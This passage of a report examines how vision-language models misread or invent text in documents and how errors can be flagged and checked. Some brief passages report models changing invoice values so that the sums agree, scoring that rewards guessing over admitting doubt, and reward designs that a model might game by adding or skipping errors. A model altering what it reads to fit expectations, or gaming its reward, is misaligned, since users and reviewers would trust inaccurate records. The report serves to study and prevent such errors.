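Arithmetic checks, such as adding up the line items, do not require the image, but they can miss altered values. Wang and colleagues also found that models sometimes change values on complex invoices so that the sums agree.

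### From wrong fields to wrong documents

A small error rate per field can affect many documents. If a system gets each field right 99.5% of the time, each document has 20 fields, and errors are independent, then

share of documents with no errors = 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905

so about 9.5% of documents contain at least one error. In a batch of 10,000 documents, that is about 950.

Errors are rarely independent, since one faint scan can make several fields wrong. If a batch has 1,000 wrong fields, the number of affected documents depends on how many of those fields are in the same document.

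| Pattern of errors | Documents with at least one error |
|---|---|
| All 20 fields of a document are wrong together | 50 (0.5%) |
| Errors are independent | about 950 (9.5%) |
| No document has more than one error | 1,000 (10%) |

The usual calculation therefore gives a result close to the worst case. When errors cluster on bad pages, they affect fewer documents, and those documents may be easier to spot.

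Errors are also harder to find when a model's reading of one field depends on another. Software can check a cheque by comparing the amount in words with the amount in figures. Choi and colleagues studied cheques on which related fields disagree. A model may return matching values for these anyway, so the comparison finds no error. Choi and colleagues caution that matching values can also result from other errors or common defaults.

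An average can also hide one very bad field. If 19 fields are 99.9% accurate and a 20th is 92% accurate, the average is still 99.5%, but about four fifths of the errors are in that one field. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found large differences between fields on 750 cheque images. Most models identified the bank almost perfectly, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 304 correct dates and 686 false ones.

### Incidents, experiments and fears

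The evidence on invoices and expenses comes from experiments. On Wang and colleagues' receipt benchmark, Gemini-3-Pro made 516 errors that they classed as hallucinations. A small Qwen model they trained for the task tended to leave fields out, with 849 missing values. Missing values are also errors, but a reviewer can see an empty cell. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026) reports examples from a similar test, where models read a tax of 2.32 as 4.32, entered a net total as the gross amount, and returned an address that was not in the image. Neither study traces an error to a real payment.

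Sources on prescriptions and laboratory reports mostly warn of harm rather than document it. In *Why AI should read every number twice*, Oberoi (2026), a co-founder of the company Chaidojo, warns that a smudged unit can turn milligrams into micrograms, making a value wrong by a factor of a thousand. His article is an opinion piece and describes no actual case. *In-depth analysis of the impact of OCR errors on named entity recognition* (Hamdi, Linhares Pontes and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2012 study of pathology reports in which modest OCR errors had no perceptible effect on a simpler task, extracting the items needed to notify authorities of cancer cases. Those errors came from traditional OCR, and the result provides little evidence about doses.

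Lee and colleagues say that rewriting may cause problems in legal and medical records, but they report no incident.

Experiments have used identity documents, including He and colleagues' damaged identity cards. The Berrutti archive of the Uruguayan dictatorship provides further evidence about identifiers. In *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription*, Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues (2026) marked 5,209 names, dates, places, organisations and identifiers (including numbers for people, documents and laws) in the 175 public pages. The table shows the percentage that some of the 18 systems tested reproduced exactly.

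| System | Type | All marked items | Names of people | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, ordinary mode | General VLM | 85.4 | 84.9 | 79.2 |
| Chandra-OCR 2 | OCR-specialised VLM | 73.1 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | General VLM | 68.0 | 59.1 | 57.9 |
| docTR | Traditional | 59.0 | 53.0 | 70.1 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | OCR-specialised VLM | 57.9 | 48.4 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | OCR-specialised VLM | 55.7 | 40.2 | 28.2 |
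| Tesseract | Traditional | 49.4 | 44.3 | 35.4 |

DocTR came thirteenth overall but second on identifiers. One would expect this if VLMs gain much of their advantage from context, which helps with a country's name but hardly at all with a file number. Qwen 3.6, a VLM, still did best on both. Its reasoning mode had the lowest median character error rate on these pages but reproduced far fewer names than its ordinary mode. Pages had between 2 and 375 marked items, so failures on a few long lists could explain much of the difference.

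These percentages cover only items that are on the page. Mariño and colleagues acknowledge that a system would score 100% if it copied every name correctly but also added ten invented ones.

### The DAISY test

Blind people often use a screen reader, a program that reads text aloud, and cannot compare what they hear with the printed page. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* tests how well nine tools convert documents for these readers. The test used one document, the 317-page final report of a Canadian inquiry into a mass shooting. Each comparison covered about 70,000 words, so the two million in the title is probably the total for about thirty runs.

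The testers first used the text stored inside the PDF as the correct version. They matched its paragraphs with those in each conversion and compared them word by word, leaving out tables and paragraphs of fewer than 100 characters. The conversion by Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 differed from the stored text in 3.34% of words, but most of the differences were due to errors in the stored text. The stored text had stray hyphens in about 478 places and wrongly lower-case letters in about 175, as in "COvID-19". The testers therefore checked the remaining differences against the page by eye.

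| Tool | Type | Confirmed changes to the text |
|---|---|---|
| ABBYY FineReader 14 | Traditional OCR | 7 with English only, 1 after adding French |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, original prompt | General VLM | 4 in one run |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, instructed to copy exactly | General VLM | 0 to 2 per run |
| Marker | Document parser | 7 rewritings in every run, plus misread letters in some |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | OCR-specialised VLM | 8 to 12 per run |
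| Mistral OCR | Commercial service | "Portapique" became "Portuguese" 3 to 5 times per run, plus a few smaller changes |
| Equalify Reflow | Layout software, with Claude editing the result | About 260 altered quotation marks and one corrected typo per run, plus up to 3 paraphrases |

Four errors in 70,000 words is a very low rate, but one of them changed the surname "Mae" to "Mac". Misreading "Portapique" as "Portuguese" is a serious error in a record of the shootings, which began in that community. Marker changed "denturist", a maker of dentures, to "dentist". In one run, Equalify Reflow changed Highway 4 to Highway 2.

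Some errors recurred in every run. Mistral OCR produced "Portuguese" in all five of its runs, and Marker made the same seven rewritings in all seven of its runs. Rerunning a tool and comparing the outputs would not reveal these errors, but it would reveal most of Equalify Reflow's paraphrases, which differed from run to run.

Gemini altered two Mi'kmaq proper nouns even when instructed to copy exactly, according to the DAISY Consortium's list of errors, so the consortium goes too far in concluding that the instruction made the model safe on names, places and facts. The size of the improvement is also uncertain because the original prompt had only one run.

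The document was a clean digital file, so the results probably don't apply to poor scans. The testers also excluded tables and short paragraphs, which contain much of the text where context helps least, such as columns of figures. On ordinary prose, though, Gemini's version would serve a blind reader better than the stored text. Screen readers use the stored text, so people who open the published PDF with one hear "MassCasualtyCommission" as a single word, an error that no VLM caused.

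### Search and the recognition of names

Archives and companies often run other software on transcriptions. Named entity recognition marks the names of people, places and organisations, and entity linking connects each name to an entry in a reference source such as Wikipedia. Errors in names also matter a great deal for search. Hamdi and colleagues cite an estimate that four in five queries to Gallica, the French national library's digital portal, contain a name.

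Hamdi and colleagues measured the effect of OCR errors by turning news articles into page images, adding blur, ink spots and other damage, and reading the images with Tesseract. A neural network recognised names in the original English text with an F1 score of 90.9. Its score fell to 87.5 on OCR of undamaged images and to 70.8 with a mixture of damage, when Tesseract misread 6.9% of characters. The same mixture lowered scores for linking names to knowledge base entries by 1 to 20 points, depending on the collection. *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025) found that OCR errors in real historical texts were more common in wrongly linked names than in correctly linked ones for every model tested.

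In *Au-delà du CER et du WER*, Jaud, Hamdi and colleagues directly measured how character errors affect search. Using 400 queries and about 40,000 short documents, they replaced characters with others that OCR software often mistakes for them. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Search method | Clean text | One wrong character in every name | Five wrong characters in every name |
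|---|---|---|---|
| Exact keywords | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Keywords, allowing small differences | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

One wrong character in every name raised the word error rate to only 16% but cut the exact keyword score by 63%. The same error in all the other words cut the score by 25%.

*Repenser l'évaluation de l'OCR pour l'extraction d'informations dans les documents commerciaux*, by Nguyen, Hamdi and colleagues, reports a similar experiment with invoices and other business documents. They estimate that errors in 2.5% of the words, all within the fields to be extracted, harm extraction as much as errors in 16% of the words. Errors outside those fields also matter, because the surrounding text includes labels and other words that help the software find a field. When the researchers damaged nearly half of all words but left those in the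 fields intact, one model's extraction score fell from over 50% to 19%.

#### Do these results apply to VLMs?

All these experiments used real or simulated errors from traditional OCR. Gardella and colleagues note that most research on the later effects of OCR errors has the same limitation, so the effects of invented or substituted words are still poorly understood.

The finding that errors in names do the most damage should carry over to VLMs, since a search for a name cannot find a page where the name is missing. Allowing for small differences rescued most searches when names had one wrong character, but this may not carry over, because "Portuguese" differs from "Portapique" in five. In the Berrutti results, docTR rose from thirteenth to fourth place when Mariño and colleagues allowed two wrong characters per item, because many of its errors were near misses such as wrong accents. Qwen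 3.6 still came first at every tolerance, so a good VLM can make up for less recoverable errors by making fewer of them.

VLM errors can also make searches return the wrong pages. A garbled name only hides a page from a search, but if a VLM puts the wrong person's name in a list of prisoners, a search for that person returns the page, and linking software may attach the record to their biography. The experiments with garbled names mainly measure lost pages, so they are a poor guide to this kind of harm.

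*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026) tested systems that search a collection and have a language model answer from the passages found, using either PaddleOCR-VL's transcriptions or the correct text. With the transcriptions, the search found 21.8 points less of the relevant material on very long pages, and answer accuracy fell by 20.2 points. On pages with unusual visual styles, the search found only 10.6 points less, but accuracy fell by 41.2 points; the system often found the right passage but gave a wrong answer from it. The study does not separate invented text from missing text or ordinary misreadings.

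When GPT-5 answered questions from the same search results, giving it page images instead of transcribed text lowered its accuracy from 73.5% to 52.9%. On visually unusual pages, however, images raised accuracy from 40.3% to 51.6%.

### How errors enter training data and scholarship

VLM transcription has grown so quickly partly because of demand for training data. According to Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026), AI developers had used most of the text on the web and turned to PDFs and paper documents for more. The research institute Allen AI introduced its olmOCR model to extract this text.

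To build training data for a language model, a developer collects PDFs, transcribes them with a VLM and filters the results. A filter that removes garbled pages will tend to keep fluent fabrications. The new model is trained on the text without the page images, and can repeat an error to people who have never heard of the original document. Errors can also spread through scholarship when a researcher finds a passage through an archive's search page, copies the transcription and publishes it. Later authors may then cite the publication instead of the archive.

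The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which describes no real technique, shows how far an error can spread, although it was not a VLM fabrication. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it partly to two articles from the 1950s, printed in two columns. Digitisation software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

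Decades later, the phrase appeared in 2017 and 2019 papers by Iranian researchers, probably through a separate mistake. In Farsi, the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. By April 2025, the phrase was in 22 papers.

Snoswell and colleagues then gave language models extracts from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think the models most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Their test doesn't show whether it came from the scanned articles or the later papers. The translation mistake could explain the phrase's appearance in the Iranian papers without any digitisation error.

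Journals were slow to correct the record. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist flagged the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in November 2022, after it had passed reviewers and editors at several journals. The chemist noticed it only because it was absurd. Springer Nature retracted one paper in 2024, citing several problems. Elsevier at first defended the wording in another paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

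### Pages that nobody would otherwise transcribe

Many archives must choose between an imperfect transcription and none at all. A typist who took ten minutes a page would need 500,000 hours, or nearly 280 years of full-time work, to transcribe the three million pages of the Berrutti archive. At the speeds Mariño and colleagues measured, one machine would take about five years with Qwen 3.6 (53.9 seconds a page) and about 20 days with docTR (0.57 seconds a page).

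Better transcription also makes documents easier to find. *Retrieval or Representation?* (2026) studied keyword search on multilingual and visually complex documents, where it had seemed to work poorly, and found that improving the transcription alone recovered most of the lost performance. Active History adds that free, open models let poorly funded institutions transcribe documents on their own computers.

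The risk depends heavily on how people use the transcription. A few wrong words do little harm to a historian who uses it to find a page and then reads the page itself. Some models make this easier by recording where each word is, so that a search can highlight it on the image. The risk is greater when a researcher uses the same text as data, for example to count names, because the count will include any names the model invented.

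Data that staff enter by hand also contain errors. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* tested a language model that filled in cancer treatment records from doctors' notes. The notes were already digital text, so the study did not test reading from images. On the test data, the model gave a specific value that differed from the one in the hospital's database in 8.6% of cases. But the database was wrong in about 7.5% of cases, so it probably caused some of the disagreements.

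## Marking doubtful text and checking it against the page

When a model reads a smudged total, it can guess, leave a gap, or guess and mark the result as doubtful. What it does depends heavily on how developers score its answers.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing can only raise a student's score. Most tests of language models work this way, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests for hallucination won't change this, and that the main tests need new scoring.

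Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

This is positive only if p > λ/(1 + λ). With no penalty, any guess is worthwhile. With λ = 4, the model should answer only if it is at least 80% sure. Vempala, a co-author of the paper, proposes this kind of scoring in a talk of the same title.

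With λ = 4, a model that assigns a probability of 2/3 to a 3 and 1/3 to an 8 should leave the digit blank. Long numbers require higher confidence in each digit. If each of the eight digits in an account number has a 97% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the whole number has only a 78% chance of being correct (0.97⁸).

The character error rate penalizes marking text as doubtful even more heavily. For one hidden digit, a right guess counts as no edits, and a wrong guess or a blank counts as one. Writing "[illegible]" counts as eleven edits, because it has one wrong character and ten extra ones.

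A penalty works only if the model can judge its own chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains language models to state this chance as a number and adds a Brier score to the reward. The Brier score penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model that is right 70% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.21 if it always states 70%, and 0.30 if it always states 100%. The paper reports that this training improved both accuracy and confidence estimates, but on question answering, not transcription.

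### Training a model to tag its own errors

Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, trained a VLM to put uncertainty tags around text it predicts is unreliable. The model still transcribes that text, so the reader gets its best guess along with a warning. A prompt alone often fails to produce such warnings. In the Berrutti archive example, most of the models did not follow an instruction to mark unreadable text.

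According to the summary of the paper on Paper Notes, a website that covers AI research, a word needs a tag if the model transcribes it wrongly, regardless of how clear the print is. The model can therefore complete a blurred word from context and leave it untagged, as long as the result is correct. If a sticker hides the "ti" in "Beautiful", the model could supply the letters with no mark, whereas the Leiden conventions would require brackets and the model that He and colleagues trained on damaged documents would leave a space. Even perfect tags would not show readers which letters were visible.

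The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. For the first stage, they had the original model transcribe damaged pages, compared the results with the correct text, and inserted tags around the errors. They then trained the model on about 48,000 examples, including some correct transcriptions to protect its accuracy. Without this first stage, the model almost never placed a useful tag.

The next stage used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same input. The reward combines the accuracy of the transcription with the accuracy of the tags:

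reward = (1 − e) + 0.9 × d × e × F

Here e is the error rate and F is a score for the tags. The factor d is normally 1 but falls to ½ if the output is much longer or shorter than the correct text.

F combines two measures. Precision is the share of tagged words that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that have tags. The usual combination is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

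For training, Guan and colleagues used a version that gives more weight to precision. The table shows the reward for a page where 16% of the words are wrong.

| Tags on the page | F in the training reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Every word | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| 62% of the errors, with 77% precision | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Every error and nothing else | 1 | 0.98 |

Tagging every word scores barely higher than tagging none, because most of the tagged words are correct. A page with no errors scores 1, higher than any page with tagged errors.

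The weight of 0.9 should also discourage the model from making easy mistakes just to tag them. When the researchers raised it to 1, the tag F1 rose to 0.811, but word accuracy fell from 83.9% to 76.7%. With a weight below 1, an extra error lowers the reward if the tags are already perfect. According to Paper Notes, this is always true, but there are exceptions. For example, if a 100-word page has five errors and the model tags only one of them, with no false alarms, the reward is 0.975. If the model adds a sixth error and tags it, the reward rises to 0.979. The trained model was about as accurate as the original, so it does not seem to have added errors to gain reward.

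The rules treat text missing next to a tag as if it were tagged, so a model could skip difficult passages and still get credit for them. The length factor prevents this. Without it, word accuracy fell to 78.2%.

#### What a tag F1 of 0.685 means for a reviewer

Guan and colleagues tested the model on Blur-OCR, a benchmark they made from Project Gutenberg books. They degraded the page images with noise, blur, background textures, covered patches and lower resolution. The benchmark has 107,520 training images and 2,048 test images. The trained model reached a tag F1 of 0.685 for whole words.

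Claude Opus 4 scored 0.205, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.163 and GPT-4o 0.039. These low scores are unsurprising because the models, from 2024 and 2025, had not been trained on Blur-OCR or its tags. Simpler methods of finding errors are a more useful comparison. The original Qwen model's token probabilities gave an F1 of 0.410, and disagreement among five models gave 0.491.

Paper Notes gives a recall of 62.0%, which implies a precision of about 77%. On a 1,000-word page with 161 errors, the model would tag about 130 words, 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who corrected every tagged word would have checked 13% of the page and removed 62% of the errors. The other 61 errors would remain in the untagged text, at a rate of about one word in fourteen. The tags are therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but the rest of the page still needs checking if its accuracy matters.

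Results on real documents could differ, because the damage in Blur-OCR is artificial and its pages come from published books, which a language model may have partly memorized. Context is much less helpful for reading invoice numbers and surnames.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Developers can also look for doubtful text without retraining the model. The easiest method is to flag any value to which the model gave a low probability. The lowest single probability within a value is a better warning than the average, which can hide one doubtful digit. If seven digits of an account number have a probability of 0.99 and the eighth has 0.5, their geometric mean is still 0.91.

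*Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of deciding when a VLM should decline to answer a question about text in an image. It counted a decision as correct if the model answered correctly or declined when its answer would have been wrong. The table gives results for two small models on OCRBench v2, a broad set of OCR questions. The first row follows from their other scores.

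| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Always decline | about 56% | about 60% |
| Tell the model to answer "I don't know" if uncertain | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Ask the model to rate its answer from 1 to 5 | 59.2% | 43.6% |
| Average token probability | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| Agreement among five runs | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Train a VLM to judge the answer | 76.8% | 76.0% |
| Train small classifiers on internal activations | 78.9% | 79.7% |

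The models rarely answered "I don't know" even when told they could, so offering that option did worse than declining every question. Token probabilities were informative but far from reliable. The classifiers did best, but they require access to the model's activations and may not work on other kinds of image. When Yao and colleagues trained the classifiers on questions about charts, maps and web pages and tested them on OCRBench v2, the result for Qwen fell to 50.1%.

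A VLM's stated confidence may be least useful on the most damaged images. *Know What You do Not Know* tested three VLMs on damaged images and found that their confidence estimates became less accurate as the damage increased.

The right probability threshold also depends on the type of content. In *Reading or Reasoning?*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that OCR models spread their probability over many more options in tables and formulas than in plain text, so a threshold that works for paragraphs may flag far too many table cells.

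A confidence threshold can't catch mistakes that the model makes with high confidence, which may happen when it replaces a typo with a familiar word.

### Repeated runs and the Hebrew manuscript

Running a model several times is useful if its guesses vary more than its correct readings. This often fails at a temperature of zero, where the model picks the most probable token at each step and so usually makes the same guess every time.

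Source Library, which transcribes and translates historical books, found an extreme case in 2026 when it ran Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite three times on a page from a Hebrew manuscript of the Key of Solomon, a book of magic. All three outputs were identical, at 15,957 characters each, while Gemini 3 Flash returned roughly 600. Flash Lite began with instructions for making a ring, then repeated a phrase about "a great secret hidden from all the wise of heart" until the output ended.

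Flash Lite's consistency made it look perfect on this page, while Flash looked unreliable because its three runs all differed. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.3 reduced Flash Lite's consistency on the Hebrew pages from 100% to 33%. Some randomness can therefore expose an unstable guess, but it will not expose an error to which the model assigns a high probability, such as Mistral OCR's misreading of "Portapique" as "Portuguese" in the DAISY test.

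Flash Lite's error was detectable from the length of its output. Source Library suggests rerunning any page whose transcription is more than three times as long as the collection's median. This is an easy way to find repetition loops, but it can't detect a changed name or digit.

A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was no safer. It produced 10,165 characters for the same page and 16,400 for another Hebrew manuscript, for which Flash produced 660. A higher-resolution image did not change Pro's output. Turning on step-by-step reasoning, which Source Library calls "the cure", reduced the output to between 566 and 1,009 characters.

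Reasoning clearly stopped the repetition, but the evidence does not show that it made the transcription accurate, because Source Library had no correct text to compare it with. Flash's transcription describes a silver disc to wear around the neck, while Pro's describes a clay vessel and a lead amulet for a sick person's arm. Both are a believable length, but at least one must be largely wrong.

### Agreement between different models

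Different models are less likely to repeat each other's guesses, as Gardella and colleagues saw on unreadable patches in the Berrutti archive. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to find errors without a correct transcription. Several VLMs read the same image, and software measures how much their outputs differ. If the outputs are similar, the software combines them. Otherwise, it sends the image and all the outputs to a stronger model.

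(The formula printed in the paper can't work as described. It gives three identical outputs equal shares of one third, which is the highest possible entropy for three options, when full agreement should give the lowest. The experiments presumably used something different. A simple average of the edit distances between outputs would serve the same purpose.)

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 PDF pages whose transcriptions people had graded. It sorted the transcriptions by quality with an F1 of 48.0 to 51.3 out of 100, compared with 36.1 to 40.0 for VLMs prompted to judge the text against the image. The method did better than the VLMs on every grade below nearly perfect. GPT-4o, used as a judge, was better at recognising nearly perfect transcriptions, with an F1 of 72.1 against the method's 57.3.

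On OCRBench, the full system scored 907 out of 1,000, compared with 888 for the best single model. Sending 7.3% of the inputs to a stronger model accounted for only 5 points of the improvement, and combining the outputs accounted for the rest.

Agreement between models is strong evidence that a reading is correct only if the models make independent mistakes. Suppose two models each misread a certain digit 2% of the time and are equally likely to output any of the nine wrong digits. If their errors are independent, they will agree on a wrong digit about once in 22,500 readings. If half of each model's errors have a common cause that leads both to the same wrong digit, they will agree on a wrong digit about once in 100 readings.

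Two models can easily make the same error, and comparing their outputs won't reveal it. Both can add up the same receipt and report the same invented total, or replace the same misspelling with the same dictionary word. Some models have also learned from another model's transcriptions, as LightOnOCR-2 did from Qwen's. Comparing models should therefore work better for detecting guesses at illegible text than for detecting changes to legible text.

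### Traditional OCR as a second reader

A traditional OCR program is good for checking a vision-language model's reading because it relies much less on language. *DianJin-OCR-R1* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Chinese seal belonging to the ninth villagers' group of a village in Yong'an. Qwen2.5-VL-7B read it as the seal of the Yong'an branch of a rural credit cooperative. PP-StructureV3, a traditional toolkit, misread three characters but kept "ninth villagers' group". Despite those errors, comparing the two outputs would have revealed the invented institution.

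This comparison is most useful on clear print. Lee and colleagues found that traditional programs usually copied misspelt words as printed, so their output can reveal where a VLM has corrected the spelling. On poor scans, the programs disagree with VLMs too often. Tesseract misread about 30% of the words on a typical Berrutti page, so a reviewer checking every disagreement would have to look at nearly a third of the text, most of which the better VLMs had read correctly.

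Some systems use a VLM only when a dedicated recogniser has low confidence, as *BLPR* (2026) does for licence plates. This keeps the VLM from rewriting clear plates. But the VLM then gets the plates with the weakest visual evidence, and the surrounding text is little help with a registration number.

#### Letting the VLM see the other reading

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to combine its own reading of an image with those of two specialised OCR tools. The model transcribes the image before it receives the tools' output, then compares the versions and writes a final answer. They used 1,024 training examples for each of three tasks: reading seals, tables and formulas.

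| Version of the model | Seals read correctly | Table score (TEDS) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.7% | 85.3 |
| Original, with tools | 56.0% | 86.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no tools | 63.4% | 89.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, with tools | 76.6% | 90.1 |

The tools helped greatly with seals but added almost nothing for tables once the model had been trained with reinforcement learning. Even the best version misread nearly a quarter of the seals. The study does not count invented text separately from other mistakes.

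Chen and colleagues instruct the VLM to "look again" before it answers, and its attention to the image rises at that point, but this does not by itself show that the image determined the answer. The VLM still writes the final text, so it can override a tool's correct reading. For important fields, keeping both readings and sending any disagreement to a person is safer.

### Cropping and rereading

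A crop can give the model detail that it lost by shrinking the whole page. In a scan at 300 dots per inch, 9-point type is about 37 pixels high, compared with 16 on a page shrunk to 1,540 pixels. A tight crop also removes the surrounding text, so a model given only the total on a receipt can't guess that number by adding up the items.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, test whether a reading is stable across slightly different views of a crop. The software shows the model the original crop and four shifted, recropped or rescaled versions. It discards outputs that are too long for the space the text occupies. It then accepts the most common reading if at least three outputs remain, at least half of them agree exactly, and the others are not too different. Otherwise it sends the crop for review.

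The table gives results for the official IIIT5K test set of 3,000 cropped word images. The last column shows the error rate when the software instead used average token probability to accept about the same share of readings.

| Model | Readings accepted | CER of all readings | CER of accepted readings | CER with a probability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 89.5% | 110.5% | 8.4% | 30.9% |
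| Gemma3 4B | 94.9% | 7.4% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| GLM-OCR | 95.7% | 6.3% | 4.0% | 4.4% |

Most of LLaVA-Phi3's improvement came from rejecting very long outputs and other severe failures. Of the readings the software accepted, 23% still contained an error. For GLM-OCR, a specialised model, rereading was only slightly better than a probability threshold, and reading five views takes about 4.5 times as long as reading one.

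Gong and colleagues tested only words and short crops, so the results may not apply to whole documents. Moving the crop also can't reveal a covered letter, so the model may make the same guess in all five views.

### Rendering the output

Software can also turn the transcription back into an image and compare it with the original. This is particularly useful for formulas, since the same formula can have several correct encodings that look identical on the page. A text comparison would wrongly report the differences between these encodings as errors.

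Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-EDR*, trained a model called DocEDR to make this comparison and correct any errors in the transcription. The model receives the original crop, the transcription and a rendering of the transcription. After editing the text, it can request a new rendering to check the result.

The researchers tested DocEDR on 900 outputs from real OCR models, half of them text and half formulas. In total, 457 were correct and 443 had errors.

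| Result | DocEDR |
|---|---|
| Correctly classified as right or wrong | 94.8% |
| Faulty outputs repaired so that they looked right | 86.2% |
| Correct outputs preserved | 93.4% |
| Missing or extra content overlooked | 4.0% |
| Wrong characters or words overlooked | 4.6% |
| Errors of structure overlooked | 8.7% |

Without the rendering, DocEDR wrongly rejected 8.9% of correct outputs with unusual encodings, compared with 4.8% when it had one.

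Real transcriptions contain a much smaller share of errors than this test does. At the rates in the table, DocEDR would repair about 17 of the 20 errors in a batch of 1,000 outputs but damage about 64 correct outputs. It should do less damage on ordinary text, since many of the correct outputs in the test had unusual encodings chosen to be difficult. DocEDR made fewer than 0.5% of 4,760 other text blocks worse, and it reduced average errors for all four OCR systems that had produced them. Checking and repair took an average of 0.7 to 1.2 seconds per formula on one data-centre graphics card.

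DocEDR is a VLM, so its language prior could lead it to overlook the same errors as the model it checks, such as confusing "problem" with "prbolem", which look very similar when rendered. The test also provides little evidence about illegible text, because its labels depend on a known correct transcription. If the original total is a grey smear, a rendered "19.25" will look different from it, but DocEDR can only keep or edit the number, not mark it as unreadable.

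### Locations, sums and checksums

Linking each value to its place on the page makes every other check easier. *GutenOCR* (2026) is a family of VLMs that return text with boxes showing where it is, and can also search a page for a given string. In the paper's tests, the models were much better at locating text and reading individual lines than the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from, but somewhat less accurate on whole pages than specialised systems.

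If a model returns an order number with a bounding box that contains only white paper, simple software can detect that there is no ink. But a model can also attach an invented value to a smudge or to the wrong text, so someone still has to compare the value with the cropped image.

Adding up the amounts tests whether they are consistent. If items of 120.00 and 80.00 plus tax of 40.00 do not match a total of 210.00, at least one number is wrong or missing. A matching total is weaker evidence, because the model may have calculated it instead of reading it. Reading each amount from a separate crop makes this much less likely.

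Some numbers have checksums, which are extra digits calculated from the others. An international bank account number (IBAN) has two check digits, chosen so that the result of a standard calculation leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Any single wrong digit breaks this rule, and a number invented at random passes only about one time in 97. If exactly one digit is illegible, software can work it out from the rest, and should mark it as restored. Most invoice numbers have no checksum, and a valid checksum in an IBAN doesn't show that the account belongs to the seller.

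### Reviewing an invoice

These checks can work together on a single document, such as a made-up invoice from a plumber. The invoice number box is empty, the seller's name is "Smyth Plumbing", the invoice date is 3 March and the work date is 27 February.

1. The software keeps the original scan and asks a VLM for each value and its location. The output format allows "missing" and "unreadable" in every field.
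2. It crops each location from the full-resolution scan and checks for ink.
3. A traditional OCR program reads each crop without access to the VLM's answer.
4. The software checks the sums and the IBAN, and compares the seller and account with those already on file.
5. Any missing value, low probability, disagreement or failed check goes to a reviewer. The reviewer sees the crop with its printed label and types the value before seeing either program's answer, because retyping catches far more errors than comparing by eye.
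6. A reviewer also types the invoice number, total and IBAN from every invoice, since mistakes in these fields can cause wrong or duplicate payments.

| Field | On the page | VLM's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | Empty box | 2026-0417 | Caught, because the crop has no ink |
| Seller | Smyth Plumbing | Smith Plumbing | Caught, because traditional OCR reads "Smyth" |
| IBAN | Clear print | One digit wrong | Caught by the checksum |
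| Total | 240.00, badly faded | 240.00, calculated from the items | Sent to the reviewer, who marks it as unreadable or confirms it |
| Invoice date | 3 March | 27 February | Passes |

The wrong date passes the checks because 27 February is printed in the crop, both programs read it correctly, and no sum depends on it. A reviewer would notice the label "date of work", but nothing flags this field for review.

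Other errors can pass these checks too. Both programs may read a handwritten 7 as a 1 in a part number, or the VLM may skip a line that has no price. If the VLM misses a note such as "do not pay before inspection", there is no extracted value to crop for review, and the omission doesn't affect the sum check. A reviewer can also mistype a number as the same wrong value that the model read.

The company can estimate how many errors get through by having someone check a random sample of the values that passed. If a sample of 300 values contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is about 3/300). At a rate of 1%, with 20 fields per invoice and independent errors, about 18% of invoices would still contain at least one wrong value.
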